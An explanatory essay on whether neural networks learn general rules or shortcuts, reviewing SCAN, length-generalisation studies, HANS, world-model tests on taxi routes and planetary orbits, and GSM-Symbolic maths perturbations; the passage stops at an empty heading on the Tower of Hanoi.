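Copying is a simple rule. Language requires people to combine many rules, and someone who learns the invented verb "dax" immediately understands "dax twice". Lake and Baroni (2017) built a test of this ability, called SCAN, in *Generalization without Systematicity*. A network receives a command and has to produce a sequence of actions. For "jump around right", it should turn right and then jump, repeating the pair four times. The language has 13 words and allows 20,910 commands, so a network that learned how each word contributes to a command could carry out all of them.

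Lake and Baroni tried many kinds of recurrent network. When they picked 80% of the commands at random for training, the best design got 99.8% of the rest right. Even training on 4% of the commands gave about 93% accuracy. These results show that the networks hadn't just memorised whole commands.

The networks did far worse when the test commands differed systematically from the training commands. After training on commands that need up to 22 actions, the best network got only 20.8% right on commands that need 24 to 48. It failed partly because it stopped too soon, but even when told how many actions to produce, it got only 60.2% right.

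In another test, the training data included "jump" on its own and all combinations of the other verbs, such as "walk twice" and "run around left". The best network got 1.2% of the new "jump" commands right. With "turn left" in place of "jump", it got 90.3%, because turning left is also part of other commands, such as "walk left", so the network had seen that action in many contexts. It had seen the jumping action only with the single-word command "jump".

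The networks' internal representations fit this explanation. Lake and Baroni measured the similarity between representations of commands on a scale where 1 means that two representations point in the same direction. "Run" had a similarity of 0.73 to "look", but the closest command to "jump" scored only 0.15, so the network hadn't learned to treat jumping as the same kind of thing as running. Adding eight combined "jump" commands to the training data raised the score on the remaining ones to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%, though a person who understood "twice" wouldn't need so many examples.

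The network that did well on "turn left" could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". All 45 of its errors were on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else. Since the errors followed this pattern, the score of 90% didn't mean that the network had learned the rule and slipped at random.

Researchers disagreed about what SCAN measured. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that success on SCAN doesn't necessarily require strong generalisation. In *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), Loula and colleagues thought that a word seen only in isolation might be an unfair test, so they combined words that the network had seen in many contexts. Their networks generalised considerably more, but still not by consistent rules. Convolutional networks share weights across positions, but this doesn't make them treat "jump" like "run".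 *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that they also did better than recurrent networks on SCAN, but that their errors followed no system.

*Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) attributes the failure to real regularities in the training data, where "jump" never occurs with other words. It proposes a network that processes the order of words separately from their meanings, and this network scored much better than other recurrent networks. As with convolution, the designers built part of the solution into the network.

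### Training on many small languages

Lake and Baroni had suggested a different remedy, training a network on many tasks with similar rules so that it learns how to learn them. In 2023 they published a version of this in Nature, in which they trained a transformer on a long series of small invented languages. For each language, the network received a few example instructions with their correct outputs, then a new instruction to carry out. The words changed meaning from one language to the next, so the network could not rely on memorised meanings and had to infer them from the examples.

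They gave the same kind of task to 25 people, who had to turn nonsense words into rows of coloured circles. The people's answers matched the rules 80.7% of the time, and the network's did 82.4% of the time. The researchers had also trained the network to imitate typical human mistakes, which makes the close match less surprising.

The method also cut the error rate on SCAN's "jump" test to below 1%. During training, the researchers had shuffled which verb stood for which action, so "jump" could mean what "walk" had meant a moment earlier, and the network had to treat the verbs as interchangeable. The network learned this kind of interchangeability from the data, whereas convolution builds it into the weights. The result partly meets Hadley's challenge, because the network uses skills from earlier training to pick up a new pattern without changing its weights.

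The network still failed every command in SCAN's test of longer action sequences. It had learned to put new words into familiar patterns but not to extend those patterns.

### Tests from the theory of computation

A network that has learned a rule like column addition should keep working on inputs longer than its training examples. Researchers call this *length generalisation*. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, tested it on 15 tasks with 20,910 models. They trained the models on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested them on lengths from 41 to 500.

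The Chomsky hierarchy sorts such tasks by the kind of memory they require. To tell whether a string has an odd number of 1s, a machine only has to store whether the count so far is odd or even. Reversing a string takes more memory, but a stack is enough, because items are added and removed only at the top and so come off in reverse order. Writing a string out twice requires something like a tape, on which the machine can move back and forth.

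The following scores are percentages of correct output symbols on the longer sequences. Guessing would give 50%, or 20% for sorting. For each design, Delétang and colleagues report the best result from ten random starts and various settings. An LSTM is a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps in memory.

| Task | Recurrent | LSTM | Transformer | Recurrent with stack | Recurrent with tape |
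|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even number of 1s | 100 | 100 | 52.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Reverse a string | 62.0 | 60.9 | 62.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Write a string twice | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 52.8 | 100 |
| Add binary numbers | 50.3 | 55.5 | 54.3 | 52.7 | 100 |
| Sort symbols | 27.9 | 99.3 | 91.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 |

The recurrent networks largely followed the hierarchy. Plain ones handled tasks that need only a fixed amount of memory, and adding a stack or a tape let them do harder tasks. One exception was multiplication. Even the network with a tape failed at it, probably because multiplication takes more steps than the network could perform.

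Delétang and colleagues also looked inside some of the successful networks. On the odd-or-even task, the internal states of a recurrent network formed four clusters, one for each combination of the result so far and the last symbol. On arithmetic with brackets, a network with a stack stored its current result when a bracket opened and retrieved it when the bracket closed. These are the steps one would expect from the correct procedure, so they add to the evidence from the scores that the networks learned a rule.

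The transformers failed most of the tasks, including the simplest ones. In longer sequences, the position information a transformer relies on takes values that never came up in training, much like the fourth digit in Marcus's problem. On string reversal, the activations in the first layer looked normal at length 50 but completely different at length 150. The researchers tried five ways of handling position, including two meant for longer texts, and none solved the problem.

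They concluded that more data and larger transformers wouldn't be enough, but their evidence is limited. They trained each model from scratch on a single task, and they acknowledge that their training might have missed weights that would work. Tests up to length 500 also can't show that the successful networks would work at any length, because small numerical errors can build up over a long sequence. Accuracy did fall slightly with length on some of the tasks they counted as solved.

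### When the exact network isn't the best fit

Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir showed in 2024 that the usual training loss can favour other solutions over an exact one. They studied strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. They set an LSTM's weights by hand so that it counted the a's and handled these strings correctly at any length. Those weights did not minimise the loss.

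Suppose someone generates training strings by tossing a coin after each a to decide whether to add another. The correct prediction is then always a 50% chance of another a, however many there have been. Suppose also that the longest training string has ten a's, and only one string gets that far. On this string, a network that predicts b with certainty after ten a's has a loss one bit lower than the perfect network's, because it gives the actual outcome of the last coin toss a probability of 100% instead of 50%. But it also rules out every string with eleven a's.

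Lan and his colleagues tried the standard remedies, such as penalizing large weights, but the exact network still wasn't the optimum. Such a penalty can make the problem worse, because the gates in an LSTM use sigmoid functions, and a reliable counter needs large weights to push their outputs close to 0 or 1.

They had more success with *minimum description length*, which adds the number of bits needed to describe the network to the number needed to describe the data with the network's help. In the example, a special exception for ten a's saves one bit on the data but takes more than one bit to describe, so the plain counter has the shorter total description. The hand-built network was an optimum under this measure. However, description length changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't minimise it directly.

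A preference for short descriptions can greatly reduce the amount of data a learner needs. Thomas Chen, Tengyu Ma and Zhiyuan Li pointed out in 2025 that a learner that always picks the smallest machine consistent with its data needs examples of length at most 2n − 2 if the data came from a machine with n internal states. A machine for the odd-or-even task needs two states, so the six strings of one or two bits (0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11) are enough. The transformers in Delétang and colleagues' study were trained on far more strings, of up to 40 symbols, but did little better than guessing on longer ones. Their data contained enough information to identify the rule, but only for a learner with the right preference.

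### Which rules transformers extend to longer inputs

In 2023 Hattie Zhou and colleagues proposed that transformers tend to generalise to inputs longer than their training examples if a short program in a restricted version of RASP solves the task at every length. RASP is a programming language that Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced in 2021. Its instructions correspond roughly to what a transformer's layers can do. For example, a program can compare each position in a sequence with every other and collect information from those that match.

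Copying a string shows how the prediction works. Suppose a transformer has to copy "c a d b" and has just written "a". It can look for "a" in the original and write whatever comes next, which is "d". This program works for any length, but only if no symbol occurs twice. In "a b a c", one "a" comes before "b" and the other before "c", so the program would also have to track exact positions. Zhou and her colleagues found that transformers could copy longer strings than those in training when no symbol repeated, but not when symbols did.

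The proposal was informal because it depended on what counts as a short program. In 2024, Xinting Huang and colleagues developed a more precise account based on a related language called C-RASP. Its programs can count the earlier positions that meet a condition and compare the totals. They can easily check whether a string has more 1s than 0s, but they can't check whether the number of 1s is odd, because comparing totals doesn't show whether one of them is odd. Huang and colleagues proved that, under idealised training, transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have a C-RASP program, and their experiments largely agreed.

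This account fits two of the more puzzling results in the table. Transformers scored 91.9% on sorting, which mainly requires counting each kind of symbol, but only 52.0% on the odd-or-even task, even though the Chomsky hierarchy ranks sorting as harder. However, the proof assumes that training selects a simple network from all those that fit the data, and nobody has shown that gradient descent always does this.

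Chen, Ma and Li proved that, for a similarly idealised learner, training examples of a calculable length are sufficient for learning simple kinds of C-RASP program. This length grows with the precision of the numbers in the program. The result is more useful than knowing only that some length is enough, but it still doesn't apply directly to transformers trained by gradient descent.

The format of a task can also determine whether a rule extends. Xiao and Liu (2023), in *Conditions for Length Generalization in Learning Reasoning Skills*, studied problems that a learner solves in steps, with each step written out. They proved that the learner can solve problems of any length if two conditions hold. The first is that a single step has only finitely many possible inputs, so training can cover them all. The second is that the symbols needed for the next step always lie within some fixed distance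 of each other.

Column addition meets the condition on inputs, because each step involves two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, giving 200 possible cases. But it fails the condition on distance when the sum is written the usual way. In 47 + 38, the digits 7 and 8 are three places apart, counting the plus sign. With hundred-digit numbers, the units digits are 101 places apart. Writing the digits in pairs, column by column, would keep each pair together at any length. Zhou and her colleagues similarly found that transformers extended addition to longer numbers much better when each digit came with a marker for its place and the network wrote the units first.

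Xiao and Liu also claim that a learner can't learn a single step perfectly unless its training data cover every possible input, because otherwise some function fits all the data but gives a wrong answer for a missing input. But a particular learner won't necessarily learn that function. The convolutional network that copied unseen odd numbers had a built-in constraint that led it to the right function.

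Another approach is to lengthen the examples gradually. In 2025 Nayoung Lee and colleagues trained a transformer on sums of numbers with up to 10 digits, then had it solve slightly longer ones and trained it further on its own answers. By repeating this, they reached 100-digit addition. The network went only a little beyond its previous examples in each round, so this is a weaker achievement than going from 10 digits to 100 in one step, but nobody had to supply the answers to the longer sums.

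## How can a network score well while using the wrong rule?

Gradient descent adjusts a network to reduce the errors in its outputs, regardless of how the network produced those outputs. If a shortcut gives the right label on nearly all the training data, little error remains to move the network toward the intended rule.

### Why the easier rule wins

Take a toy classifier that tells photos of cows from photos of camels. It receives one number for the background, which is 3 for grass and −3 for sand, and one for the animal's shape, which is 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. Its output is a weighted sum,

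f = w₁·background + w₂·shape,

and the correct output is 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. Both weights start at 0. In the training photos, every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand.

Each step of gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to its input, so the background weight grows three times as fast as the shape weight. The error reaches zero at weights of 0.3 and 0.1, because 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 1. For a cow on a beach, the classifier outputs 0.3 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.8, which means "camel". Weights of 0 and 1 would have fitted the training photos equally well using only the shape, but the background was the stronger signal and training stopped once the error reached zero.

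A few exceptions in the training data help less than one might expect. Suppose one photo in 1,000 shows an animal on the wrong background. Then only weights of 0 and 1 fit every photo, and gradient descent will eventually reach them. But it removes the last of the error roughly 2,800 times more slowly than it removed most of the error at the start. For much of that time the classifier is right on 99.9% of the photos, so an engineer may well decide it has finished training.

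### How many test items it takes

Suppose a wrong rule gives a wrong answer on a fraction p of the inputs a test draws from, and the test has n items drawn at random. The chance that the wrong rule gets a perfect score is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a network's wrong rule gives the wrong answer on one in 1,000 inputs, the chance that it makes no errors on a test of 1,000 randomly drawn items is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. It takes about 3,000 items to bring that chance below 5%.

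If a test has no cows on beaches or other animals on the wrong background, a network that classifies animals by background will get a perfect score, however many photos the test contains. This can easily happen when the test photos are held out from the same collection as the training photos. A test designed to expose the shortcut needs very few photos, but someone has to think of the shortcut first. If ten photos are drawn at random from a set in which half show an animal on the wrong background, the network has about a one in 1,000 chance of getting them all right.

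Real networks also make ordinary mistakes, which hide those caused by a shortcut. If a network scores 84% on a test of 10,000 random items, chance alone typically moves the score by about 0.4 percentage points, so nobody would notice a shortcut that lowered it by 0.1 points.

### Clever Hans and shortcut learning

In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with his hoof. When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask questions they didn't know the answers to, Hans failed. The horse had been watching for tiny movements that questioners made when he reached the right number.

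Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues borrowed the name in 2019 for image classifiers with the same problem. One classifier they studied, an older type rather than a deep network, recognised horses partly by a copyright tag that appeared on many of the horse photos. In 2020 Robert Geirhos and colleagues described many similar cases in deep networks as "shortcut learning" and argued that researchers should routinely test on out-of-distribution inputs.

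### HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built HANS, a test of this kind for language. The task is to decide whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A network could get this right just by checking that every word of the second sentence occurs in the first, but then it would also wrongly classify "The actor was paid by the judge" as implying "The actor paid the judge".

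They tested for three shortcuts. A network using *lexical overlap* treats a sentence as implying any sentence made from its words. A network using *subsequence* treats it as implying any unbroken run of its words, and one using *constituent* treats it as implying any complete phrase or clause inside it.

The networks had trained on MNLI, a collection of 392,702 labelled sentence pairs. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 pairs in it for which lexical overlap gives the right answer and 261, about one in 1,500 of all the pairs, for which it gives the wrong one. In 133 of these exceptions, only the first sentence contains a negation, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A network can get those right by learning a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever that pattern appears. That leaves 128 exceptions, or about one in 3,000 pairs.

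The shortcut gives the right answer for half of the 30,000 sentence pairs in HANS and the wrong answer for the other half. The best network McCoy and colleagues tested was BERT, a transformer already trained on a huge amount of text. It scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test, and three older designs scored between 67% and 77%. The table shows each network's accuracy on HANS, where guessing would score 50%.

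| Shortcut | Example where it fails | BERT, shortcut right | BERT, shortcut wrong | Older networks, shortcut wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 95 | 16 | 1–2 |
| Subsequence | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 99 | 4 | 2–6 |
| Constituent | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 98 | 16 | 1–11 |

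A network that guessed on these sentences would score around 50%. Scores close to zero mean that the network gave the shortcut's answer nearly every time. BERT still rejected 39% of false inferences like inferring "The actor saw the doctor" from "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", but it rejected none of those that only swapped subject and object.

People did much better. On a sample of HANS, three linguists averaged 97% and 95 online workers averaged 76%, after McCoy and colleagues excluded another 105 workers who got very easy control questions wrong. The workers scored almost the same whether the shortcut gave the right answer (75%) or the wrong one (77%), so their mistakes probably came from something other than the shortcut, such as haste.

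When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new examples built like those in HANS to the training data, BERT got nearly everything in HANS right, so the networks' designs were not the main obstacle. BERT's score on the ordinary test only rose from 84.1% to 84.4%, which means a BERT that followed the shortcuts scored almost as well on that test as one that didn't.

It isn't clear that the retrained BERT had learned the intended rule either. In another experiment, McCoy and colleagues left some types of example out of the added training data, including passive sentences with a valid conclusion. For example, "The authors were supported by the tourists" implies "The tourists supported the authors". BERT had got all the examples of this type right before the extra training, but got them all wrong afterwards. The passives still in the added data all had invalid conclusions, so BERT had probably learned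 to reject passives.

Later work suggests that the few counterexamples in MNLI matter a great deal. Lifu Tu and colleagues found in 2020 that pretrained networks do better on tests like HANS because they generalise from a small number of counterexamples in the training data. When counterexamples were scarce, pretraining gave them little advantage.

### Networks that tie on the test

The same training procedure can also produce networks with nearly the same test score but different rules. In 2020 McCoy, Junghyun Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer and in the order of the examples. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test, but on sentences that swap subject and object, their scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

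D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. They found examples in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predicting patients' health from their records.

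One of their illustrations, a standard epidemic model, shows how the problem arises even without a neural network. Let β be the number of people that one infected person infects per day at the start, and let γ be the fraction of infected people who recover each day. Early on, cases grow in proportion to e^((β − γ)t), so early data can be used to estimate β − γ but not β or γ separately. For example, β = 0.5 with γ = 0.3 and β = 0.3 with γ = 0.1 both give a growth rate of 0.2, but the predicted share of the population infected at the peak is 9% for the first pair and 30% for the second.

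An independent measurement of how long people stay infected would show which prediction to trust. Similarly, neural networks should be tested under the conditions in which people will use them. Each trained copy needs its own test because it may behave differently from the last.

### Taxi routes through an impossible Manhattan

HANS tests for particular shortcuts. Another approach tests whether a network's answers are all consistent with a single picture of its subject. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) first show why checking single predictions isn't enough. Their example is a version of Connect-4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which two players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, using no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns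 are rarely full.

They then trained transformers to give directions in Manhattan. They took pick-up and drop-off points from taxi records and generated routes between them on a map of 4,580 intersections. Each transformer received the start, the destination and the turns so far, and learned to predict the next turn. Some trained on shortest routes, some on shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and some on random walks.

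For pairs of points it had never seen, 97% of the routes produced by the transformer trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible. Vafa and colleagues then applied two stricter tests. For *compression*, they took two different routes to the same intersection with the same destination and checked whether the transformer allowed the same continuations after both. For *distinction*, they compared two different situations and measured how many of the continuations legal in only one of them the transformer recognized as such. They also replaced some of the transformers' turns with random legal ones, as if the driver had met a detour. The figures are percentages.

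| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression | Distinction | Valid trips, no detours | Valid trips, 10% of turns detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100 | 10 | 20 | 99 | 8 |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 100 | 5 | 24 | 96 | 3 |
| Random walks | 100 | 50 | 100 | 99 | 100 |

Replacing just 1% of the turns with detours cut the share of valid trips from the shortest-route transformer from 99% to 69%. Its training routes averaged about 40 steps, so around a third of trips of similar length would include at least one detour. A single detour therefore seems to have been enough to make most of those trips invalid.

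The transformer trained on random walks did much better, but its routes still didn't fit a real map. When Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the street map its routes implied, some streets ran in impossible directions or had to pass over others. They also drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate, and it was much closer to Manhattan's. They concluded that the transformer was very far from recovering the real street map.

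### A faithful map that the network misreads

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a good map inside the random-walk transformer. At each layer, the transformer represents its current situation as a list of 1,600 numbers. To get a characteristic pattern for each intersection, they averaged these lists over many moments when the taxi was there and subtracted the overall average. Using these patterns, they could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy on new trips.

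That shows that the information is present, but not that the transformer uses it. To test this, the researchers subtracted the pattern for the taxi's real position and added the pattern for another intersection one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the transformer then chose the turn that would have been right from the new position. With the pattern of a random intersection, it did so in 8%. In a similar test of the streets, they inserted an intersection's pattern, gave the transformer a turn, and measured which other patterns grew most. The pattern for the correct next intersection grew most for 77% of the streets and was among the top five for 93%.

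According to Beckmann and colleagues, the transformer makes mistakes because it loses track of the taxi's position on this map. Its patterns for more than 4,500 intersections overlap because they share a small part of the 1,600 numbers. When the signal for the true position weakens, another intersection's pattern can become stronger, and the transformer outputs a turn that would be legal there. This happens most when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations made up only 0.1% of those in training, but 5.4% of those in a test that used widely separated points, as did the test behind the impossible map.

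They also dispute what the compression test measures. They examined 146 pairs of routes, each pair ending at the same intersection. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, the transformer's internal state gave the correct intersection after both routes. The failures came later, on the long and unusual continuations.

Strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the share of trips without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. But the compression score rose only from 0.52 to 0.69, and success with detours only from 63% to 72%. Confusion about position may not explain all the failures, or this repair may be too crude to remove the confusion. The transformer is still unreliable on detours, but its errors seem to come more from losing track of its position than from having an inaccurate internal map.

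The original conclusion holds up better for the transformers trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections inside the transformer trained on true shortest routes, and 17% inside the one trained with altered street lengths. Another possible problem is that the original transformers were trained on only one pass through their data. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that one pass is generally too few for performance to settle, and its transformers were trained for six passes.

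Beckmann and colleagues also noticed that intersections with the same legal turns had similar patterns. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) had reported something similar in networks trained on the board game Othello. When they trained one further to draw the board, its drawings often had squares wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves. They took this as a sign that networks learn only as much about the board as they need to predict the next move. In the taxi transformer, the grouping existed alongside a detailed map and made it more robust, because mistaking one intersection for another does no immediate harm if the same turns are legal at both.

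### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

The main experiment in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* concerned planets. Johannes Kepler described their orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force:

F = G·m₁m₂/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, then tested it on new ones. It predicted the next position with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. A high R² is easy to get because a planet doesn't move far in a week, but the transformer also clearly beat a baseline that assumed no movement.

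The researchers reasoned that a network that had found Newton's laws should quickly learn other quantities that depend on the same masses, positions and velocities. So they made 100 small data sets of such quantities and trained a separate copy of the transformer on each. The copies often gave different answers for solar systems in nearly the same state and similar answers for systems in very different states.

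They then trained the transformer to predict the force itself and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Over five samples of solar systems they got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)),

which doesn't depend on distance at all and never varies by more than a factor of two. The same search recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. A simpler setting with only two bodies of similar mass didn't help the transformer.

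These formulas show that the network's force predictions were poor, but they probably don't show that it was following five strange laws. A search for the best formula always returns one, even when the predictions are mostly noise.

A more basic objection is that the transformer didn't need Newton's laws to predict its training data. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on each other, so every planet in the simulation moved on an exact Keplerian ellipse. A network that computed the ellipse from past positions and continued along it would have a correct rule for every orbit in the data. It would go wrong only on other questions, such as those about forces or three heavy bodies pulling on one another. Vafa and colleagues could answer that this is their point, since people hope that networks will learn the deeper law just by learning to predict accurately.

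Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure partly to the way the transformer received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so neighbouring positions were as unrelated at the start of training as distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that the trained transformer had only partly learned which bins lie close together. A circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Because the network couldn't measure distance well, it could hardly compute a force that depends on distance.

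Liu and colleagues therefore trained new transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding some random noise to make the networks more stable. What the networks learned depended on how many past positions they received. With 100 positions, the researchers could read the dimensions of the ellipse from a network's internal values almost perfectly (an R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, they could read the force better than the ellipse (about 0.999 versus 0.9).

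It makes sense that a network given a planet's last two positions would learn the force, because continuing the planet's motion in a straight line is easy and nearly everything else the network has to compute is the force. Take a planet on a circular orbit at a distance of 1, in units where gravity there produces an acceleration of 1. It is now at (1, 0), and 0.2 time units ago it was at (0.980, −0.199). Without gravity, it would move in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199) 0.2 time units later. Gravity pulls it toward the sun by about 0.2² × 1 = 0.04, which puts it at (0.980, 0.199), correct to three decimal places.

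Liu and colleagues therefore came close to choosing the rule when they chose the input. Their setup was also simpler than the original, with a single time step and the same sun in every system, so the network didn't have to infer the sun's mass. They showed that the force could be read from the network, but they didn't alter it to see whether the predictions changed.

They speculate that a force-based network would cope better with situations unlike its training data, but it did worse on ordinary orbits. The transformers with long histories made more accurate predictions because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. Someone choosing between these networks by test score would have picked the one that fits ellipses.

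## Do language models keep their accuracy when problems are changed?

Language models train on so much text that nobody can list all the shortcuts it might contain. Researchers therefore often change problems that a model already solves and check whether its accuracy holds, rather than looking for one shortcut at a time.

Some changes, such as a new name in a word problem, shouldn't affect the answer. Others change how many steps it takes to apply the rule. If someone buys apples on five days instead of one, the rule for the total is the same, but there are more sums to get right.

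If accuracy drops on the changed problems, the model may never have learned the rule, but the drop may have other causes. The original problems may have been in the model's training data (known as contamination), which would have inflated the original score. The new numbers may be harder to calculate with, the new wording may be ambiguous, or the full answer may be longer than the model can write.

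### New names and numbers

GSM8K is a popular collection of over 8,000 grade-school maths problems. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 of GSM8K's test problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, and made 50 versions of each. They gave the resulting 5,000 problems to 25 models, along with eight solved examples and an instruction to work step by step.

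They also made some problems longer. In one of them, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. An added clause lowers the rate to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which makes the answer $24. A second added clause then takes 25% off bills over $10, which makes the answer $18.

The table gives the percentage of problems that some of the models got right.

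| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

New names and numbers made almost no difference to GPT-4o but lowered the accuracy of Gemma2-9b-it, a much smaller model, by 8 points. The new numbers caused most of the drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected contamination, and they also hypothesised that the models can't reason logically and instead imitate the steps of solutions in their training data.

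If Gemma had seen the original problems in training, its 87% score on them overstates its ability, and its 79% on the new problems is the better estimate. But 79% is still far more than a model could get by remembering answers.

The smaller models' errors on problems with extra clauses are harder to dismiss as random slips. If a model made such slips at a constant rate, each extra step should multiply its accuracy by about the same factor. Gemma's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 68.1% with one extra clause, a factor of 0.86, and then to 41.8% with two, a factor of 0.61. The second clause may have taken more steps, since a discount that applies only above $10 requires a comparison as well as a calculation. The extra clauses did not lower the accuracy of o1-preview, an early *reasoning model*, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers.

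### How much of the drop is real

When a model gets 87% right on a 100-question test, chance alone typically moves its score by about 3.4 points. Ivanova and colleagues argued in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) that the statistical test in *GSM-Symbolic* should have allowed for this variation. In an appendix to *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues defended their test but conceded that their results would not be statistically significant under the critics' assumptions.

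Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the 25 models, all fairly small, using a method that lets each template have its own difficulty. The change in accuracy was statistically significant for 8 of the 20, which is still well above the one expected by chance. The nonsignificant results for the other 12 don't show that their accuracy didn't drop.

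Długosz and colleagues also found that the new problems contained larger numbers than the originals. After they corrected for this, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. One model, Phi-2, kept its accuracy on the new versions when it could write a short program to do the calculation, so its trouble was probably with arithmetic. For two others, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, they found no better explanation than patterns learned from the training data.

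### Five smaller kiwis

The last column of the table covers problems with a clause that sounds relevant but isn't. In one of them, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Both o1-mini and the small model Llama3-8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

Clauses like this lowered the accuracy of every model Mirzadeh and colleagues tested, in one case by over 65 points. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem without the clause mostly didn't help.

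Some of the problems are less clear than the one about kiwis. In one, ten loaves cost $9 each and ten muffins $3 each, and the question is how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $60. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. A person might do the same, because people don't usually add a condition to a question unless it matters. Giving these problems to people would show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the wording.

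Some later models handle distractions much better. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) added irrelevant sentences to the same 100 problems, among other changes. The reasoning model o4-mini got 98% of the original problems right and scored 97% with the distractions, on a measure that gives more weight to heavily altered problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 94% and 95%, while the older GPT-4o-mini fell from 89% to 68%. Mirzadeh and colleagues used different clauses, which may have been more misleading.

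The improvement doesn't extend to every model or language. In *DAGGER* (2026), reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points when maths problems in Bangla contained distracting information. They still did better than ordinary models, one of which fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set of problems.

### Multiplying longer numbers

Multiplication is a test of length generalisation that gets harder quickly as the numbers get longer. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes nine single-digit products, while multiplying two five-digit numbers takes 25 and more carrying and adding.

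In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit multiplications right, and that its accuracy fell to nearly zero as the numbers got longer. To rule out a lack of training examples as the cause, they trained the older GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. GPT-3 became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had been trained on but failed on larger ones. The result was the same when they added the written steps to the training examples, and when they continued training long after the model had stopped improving.

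The models' wrong answers were often partly right. For example, 347 × 286 is 99,242, and the last digit can be found from 7 × 6 = 42 alone. The first digit of a product also depends heavily on the first digits of the two numbers. The models had learned both regularities, which can make an answer look nearly right without the rest of the calculation. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models matched pieces of a problem to calculations in their training data. They also proposed that small errors early in a calculation spread to later steps, which would make models fail on long problems even if they used the right method.

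Models have since become much better at this. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models now solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications without writing any steps. Even the best models still can't do five-digit multiplication this way. Few people could do it in their heads either, so this limit is weak evidence that the models lack the rule.

### The Tower of Hanoi

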